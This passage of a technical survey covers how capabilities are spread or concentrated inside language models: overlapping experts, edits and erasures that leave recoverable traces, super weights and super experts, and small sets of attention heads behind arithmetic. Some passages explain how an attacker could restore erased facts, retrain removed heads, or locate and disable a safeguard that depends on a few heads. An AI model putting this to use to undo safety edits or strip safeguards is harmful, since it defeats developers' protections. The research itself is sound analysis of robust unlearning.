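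The measure compares only the experts' inputs, and two experts can compute different things from similar inputs. A high overlap is therefore a reason to ablate them together, but it does not prove that they are copies.

By contrast, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that two experts share, on average, almost none of their dominant features. It uses a sparse autoencoder to list these features for each of 128 experts in one layer of a Qwen3 model. Some pairs do cover the same subject. For example, two experts both handle JavaScript web programming, but only about 5 percent of their combined features are common to both. They seem to do different tasks within that subject rather than duplicate each other, and deleting one would probably leave much of the model's JavaScript ability in place.

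Developers may also have more success looking for a subject in neurons than in whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the most important neurons for different texts in six models. The sets overlap more when the texts come from the same domain.

Load balancing is a plausible reason that experts share subjects, since it forces a frequent subject onto several experts. But none of these studies trained the same model with and without balancing, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of similar hidden states or positive feedback.

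### Facts that are suppressed but not removed

Hidden redundancy also affects attempts to edit facts stored in a trained model. ROME and MEMIT do this by changing weights in one or a few feedforward layers. After an edit, a model might answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The answer alone doesn't show whether the edit erased the original fact or only blocked it.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different factual edits to a model. They trained one mask per model and method on up to 3,000 edits, then applied it to edits of other facts. Each mask set between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of one edited layer's weights to zero. In three models, the original answer was more likely than the edited one for at most about 7 percent of the new edits before masking, and for 68 to 82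 percent after.

The mask was not trained on the test facts, so it can't have supplied the original answers, and the models must still have contained them. Holmov and colleagues trace the suppression to later attention layers, which attend too strongly to the signal from the edited layer. The test facts covered the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so the mask may work less well on other kinds.

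*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports another kind of trace. Most methods for erasing a concept change only the feedforward layers, but a model also stores information in its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, may share features related to Harry Potter. The paper's method, EMBER, finds such features and subtracts them from the embeddings of at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary.

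They erased 18 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned the model on a few paragraphs about each concept, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. The CRISP and SNMF methods in the table suppress a concept's features in the feedforward layers. The original model scored 84 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent.

| Method | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
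| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29% | 35% |

RMU looked equally successful with and without EMBER until the model relearned the concept. The embeddings make it easier for the remaining layers to relearn the concept, but they aren't a second copy of the skill, since a vector for "Hogwarts" can't answer a question by itself.

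Shared training is enough to explain the spread in this case. Text about Harry Potter updates the embeddings and the feedforward layers together, so both can store part of the concept regardless of which learns faster. EMBER edits only English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect an erased concept to remain accessible through other languages.

### Relearning as a test

Relearning can detect traces that are too weak to affect a test score. The equation for a two-layer pathway gives a sense of this. If the full skill has strength 1 and a pathway of strength $c$ remains after a deletion, the strength grows at the rate $2c(1-c)$, and the time needed to regain 90 percent of the skill is

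$$t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{9\,(1-c)}{c}.$$

| Strength left after deletion | Relearning time, compared with a start from 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 39% |

A remnant of 1 percent would be hard to detect in a test, but it cuts the relearning time by 40 percent. Measuring that reduction requires a comparison with a model that never learned the skill, which is why the relearning results for masked models included filtered models. Suslik and colleagues measured the accuracy regained after a fixed amount of retraining, not the speed of relearning, and they had no such model for comparison. The rise from 29 to 35 percent could therefore come from traces of the concept or from what the model learned from the retraining paragraphs.

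One way to separate these is to retrain on some facts and test on others, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. Even then, fast relearning doesn't prove that a copy survived, because a model can infer some missing facts from related knowledge. Fast relearning also doesn't show where a copy is, so a developer who wants to delete it still needs joint ablation.

Slow relearning can also be misleading if the deletion has weakened the whole model, which Shilov and colleagues tested for with early-stopped models. The speed of relearning also depends on the text, the learning rate and which parameters can change, and an attacker may find a faster combination than the developer did. The attacker may not need to retrain on the missing facts, since the mask that Holmov and colleagues trained restored facts that were not used to train it.

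## Capabilities that depend on very few parameters

Some functions in a trained model have no effective backup, so a tiny change can disable them. The side effects of that change matter a great deal to a developer. If a model's arithmetic depends on five attention heads, switching them off may remove arithmetic and little else. But zeroing a single weight that the whole model depends on would destroy all of its capabilities, including arithmetic.

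### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, cut its average accuracy on seven tests from 70 to 35 percent and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

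Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. It sits in the last matrix of an early feedforward layer, where each output value is a sum of products:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\, x_k .$$

If one neuron's activation $x_k$ and one weight $W_{jk}$ are both far above normal, their product is much larger than the other terms in the sum, and $y_j$ becomes enormous. This makes super weights easy to find. The researchers run the model on a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of this matrix spike. The positions of the input and output spikes give $k$ and $j$, respectively. No model they examined had more than six super weights, and instruction tuning did not change their positions.

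Without its super weight, Llama-7B mostly predicts very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81 percent. With the super weight removed, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag confirmed the collapse in five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead of looking for activation spikes, and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models have super weights, but the evidence is weak because a super weight need not be among the largest. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the second five, Su, Li and colleagues had already found four super weights by searching for spikes,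 and zeroing them turned the model's output into gibberish (*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, 2025).

### Super experts

Su and colleagues' paper is mainly about a similar dependence in mixtures of experts. They recorded each expert's largest output value on sample texts. An expert counts as a super expert if it is in a layer where extremely large hidden-state values form and its largest output is both in the top 0.5 percent and more than a tenth of the overall maximum.

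In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of 6,144 experts qualify, with values of 744, 540 and 430. The next-highest value is 64. In DeepSeek-R1, ten of 15,677 experts qualify, but five of those are shared experts that process every token, and the weakest of the ten only just passes the threshold.

The table shows what happened when the researchers skipped the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Test | Intact | Without super experts |
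|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (multiple-choice science) | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| MMLU | 77.8% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| MATH-500, with long written reasoning | 88.0% | 1.4% |

Skipping three random experts, even from the same layers as the super experts, changed almost nothing. As a stricter control, Su and colleagues removed three last-layer experts that, like the super experts, had extreme outputs. Perplexity rose from 8.70 to 8.71, whereas removing the super experts raised it to 59.86.

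Removing the super experts hurts mathematics scores most, but the format of the tests probably explains much of this apparent link to mathematics. The damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which ruins any long answer, while a multiple-choice question only requires the model to score the right option above the others. In DeepSeek-R1, removing the super experts raised perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, yet the score on MATH-500 fell from 98 to 4 percent.

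Wesel (2025) reports in *Language models are getting harder to kill* that zeroing one weight in each of Qwen3's three super experts makes the model's text incoherent. According to Su and colleagues, all three weights write to the same coordinate of the hidden state, so the experts build up one huge value over three consecutive layers. Wesel found no such weights in three other mixture-of-experts models. He attributes the difference to Qwen3 balancing load over the whole batch, which allows more specialization, but this explanation remains untested.

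### Very large activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues) describes activations that can be 100,000 times larger than others and barely change with the input. They usually occur at the first token, and many attention heads then direct most of their attention to that token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so it has to attend to some token even when none is useful.

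Su and colleagues propose that super experts start this process. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the three super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token, and their outputs create the massive activations. Removing all three experts eliminated the massive activations and about 90 percent of the attention to the first token.

Load balancing does little to prevent this. In a text of 2,000 tokens, an average Qwen3 expert processes 125, so always receiving the first token adds at most one to its load. Unlike the experts in a Standing Committee, a super expert need not process many tokens, so MaxVio would not reveal it.

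The loss of attention sinks may not explain all the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, they recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. Sinks can also partly survive without massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing one value in the first token's hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B eliminated the massive activations, but the token's share of attention in the next layer fell only from 89 to 46 percent.

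Developers may be able to avoid this dependence. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that adding gates to the attention layers of Pythia-410M reduces both sinks and massive activations. Some released models, including gpt-oss, already have a learned bias that absorbs spare attention, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

### When the concentration forms

All these ablation studies examined finished models, so they don't show how the concentration arose. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in Qwen3's base model and its post-trained versions, which means these experts had formed by the end of pretraining. Su and colleagues leave the study of how super experts form during training to future work.

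Massive activations are better documented. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked them across checkpoints of nine Pythia models. None of the models had massive activations at the start of training. The ratio of the largest activation to the median grew throughout training in the middle layers, but peaked early and then fell in the first and last few layers.

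McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, examined which coordinates of the hidden state become massive. Three runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. In the run they followed in detail, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between step 16,000 and the end, their share of the sink token's squared size rose from 55 to 99 percent.

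This resembles rich-get-richer dynamics, since the leaders emerge early by chance and their share then grows, but the measurements don't show that they grew because they were ahead. After AdamW's rescaling, support from the gradients was about as strong for coordinates that later collapsed as for those that survived. In a smaller model that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, the push behind the largest coordinate weakened in inverse proportion to its size. If every coordinate followed that rule, one twice as large as another would grow half as fast, and the gap would close. But the researchers fitted the rule only to the largest coordinate, and they don't know what determines which coordinates survive.

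A developer can still influence how large the massive activation gets by changing the strength of weight decay, $\lambda$. The activation's peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling $\lambda$ roughly halves the peak.

Even this extreme concentration contains some redundancy, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2. At step 16,000, ablating any one of the top three coordinates alone lowered the share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015. Ablating all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

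### Finding the heads behind one capability

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for small sets of attention heads that one capability needs and others don't. Testing each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Their method needs only 100 or 200. In each round, they ablate a random set of heads and record the model's accuracy on the task. They then solve

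$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - \beta_0 - \Phi x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ holds the accuracies from the $M$ rounds, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each round, and $x$ holds the unknown effect of each head. With 100 measurements and 1,024 unknowns, many solutions fit the data. The last term favours those in which most effects are zero. This approach, called compressed sensing, works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

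Switching off the five highest-ranked mathematics heads had these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Heads in total | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 | 31.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 0.2 |

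Coding losses ranged from 7 to 49 points, while losses on the general tests ranged from 1 to 4 points. Bair and colleagues also found small sets of heads for swearing and rhyming. They suggest that larger models concentrate capabilities more strongly, but their mathematics and coding results fit this pattern only for Llama.

The general tests are all multiple-choice, so they could miss damage to long answers of the kind seen with super experts. But two results suggest that the mathematics heads do something more specific than support long answers. Removing them from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its score by 60 points on an arithmetic test that doesn't require long answers, and earlier research had linked the two most important of these heads to reading the first and second numbers of a sum.

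The search also found "universal heads", which Bair and colleagues excluded from the sets above. The next table compares one universal head with the mathematics heads and with Qwen3's super experts, in percentage points.

| Parts switched off | Loss on mathematics | Loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads, Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 1 (general tests) |
| One universal head, Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 38 (general tests) |
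| Three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47 | 22 (MMLU) |

Someone who tested only mathematics would conclude that all three were specialized for mathematics. Without the universal head, the model often repeated one sentence, much like models without their super experts. Another universal head attends almost entirely to the first token, so it may be involved in the attention sink.

The method was least successful on hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, no set of heads caused a large drop on WMDP when removed. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the performance in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but removing them also severely damaged performance on MMLU. These heads probably handle the multiple-choice format, so a low WMDP score after their removal wouldn't mean that the dangerous knowledge was gone.

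Duplicated capabilities are also hard to detect by switching off heads at random. Suppose heads A and B can each perform the same task alone, and each round switches off a random tenth of all heads. B is off in only a tenth of the rounds in which A is off, so A appears to matter a tenth as much as the pair does.

Bair and colleagues studied only models that had finished training. The heads they identified for mathematics are necessary but not sufficient for it. When they kept a task's own heads but removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

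### Heads whose removal improves a task

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) asked in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* whether removing a few heads can also improve a capability. They tested three models with about three billion parameters on arithmetic, coding and two language tests. For each model and test, they selected the ten most promising heads, tried removing each of the 175 possible sets of one to three, and evaluated the best set on new questions.

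Accuracy improved in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, since 1.6 points on 500 coding problems is eight problems. These results come from finished models. Each gain was measured on the task used to choose the heads, so it doesn't show whether removing them hurt performance on other tasks.

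Nguyen and colleagues do derive the concentration from training in a toy model with three attention heads and two tasks. Both tasks contain a feature $U$, which task A should ignore and task B should multiply by $a$. The model can't tell which task it is doing, so training settles on a compromise of $a/2$. Head $h$ contributes

$$c_h = o_h v_h \tanh(q_h k_h)$$

to this total, where $q_h$, $k_h$, $v_h$ and $o_h$ are four trained weights. When the weights are small, this is nearly a product of all four, so the heads compete much like the pathways with four layers discussed earlier. The researchers prove that if the starting weights are small enough, one random head wins each feature and the others contribute almost nothing.

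With $a = 2$, both tasks have a squared error of 1 after training. If the head that learned $U$ carries no other feature, deleting it lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises it on task B to 4. Each task also has one feature of its own, and the chance that neither ends up in the same head as $U$ is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. Feedback during training thus puts each feature in a single head, but chance determines whether a developer can remove that feature alone. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results in language models.

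### Easy to switch off, easy to break

A developer can monitor five heads on every request, or switch them off for some users, with almost no extra computation. But anyone with access to the weights could do the same. None of these studies tested a safeguard, but if one depended on so few heads, a search like that of Bair and colleagues could find them with about a hundred evaluations and no training.

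Removing a few heads is also a weak way to delete a dangerous capability from a model whose weights are public. The other components that support the capability remain, so a user might only have to train replacements for the missing heads. Bair and colleagues did not measure how quickly retraining restores a capability, but in McClendon and colleagues' small model, further training rebuilt the largest massive activation after they had zeroed the weights that produce it.

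A super weight gives a developer no selective control, and it complicates quantization. Quantization saves memory by rounding numbers to a limited set of evenly spaced values. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1 and there are 127 steps, each step is about 0.016. If one number is 100, each step must be about 0.8, and most of the other numbers lose nearly all their detail. Clipping that number to 1 would keep the steps small but could destroy the function that depends on it. Yu and colleagues therefore stored the few critical values separately, which made simple rounding work much better.

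Pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights, carries a similar risk. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that when a pruned model collapses depends on a small set of critical parameters, not on the total number of parameters. A developer who deletes only a tiny share of the weights can't assume that the model's behaviour, including its safety behaviour, will stay the same.

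The risk from fine-tuning depends on which weights change. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on a science test fell from 61 percent to chance. Accuracy instead rose to 64 percent when they trained 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix, and to 67 percent when they trained LoRA adapters on the attention layers. They chose the 100 weights by size, so many were probably not super weights in the original sense.
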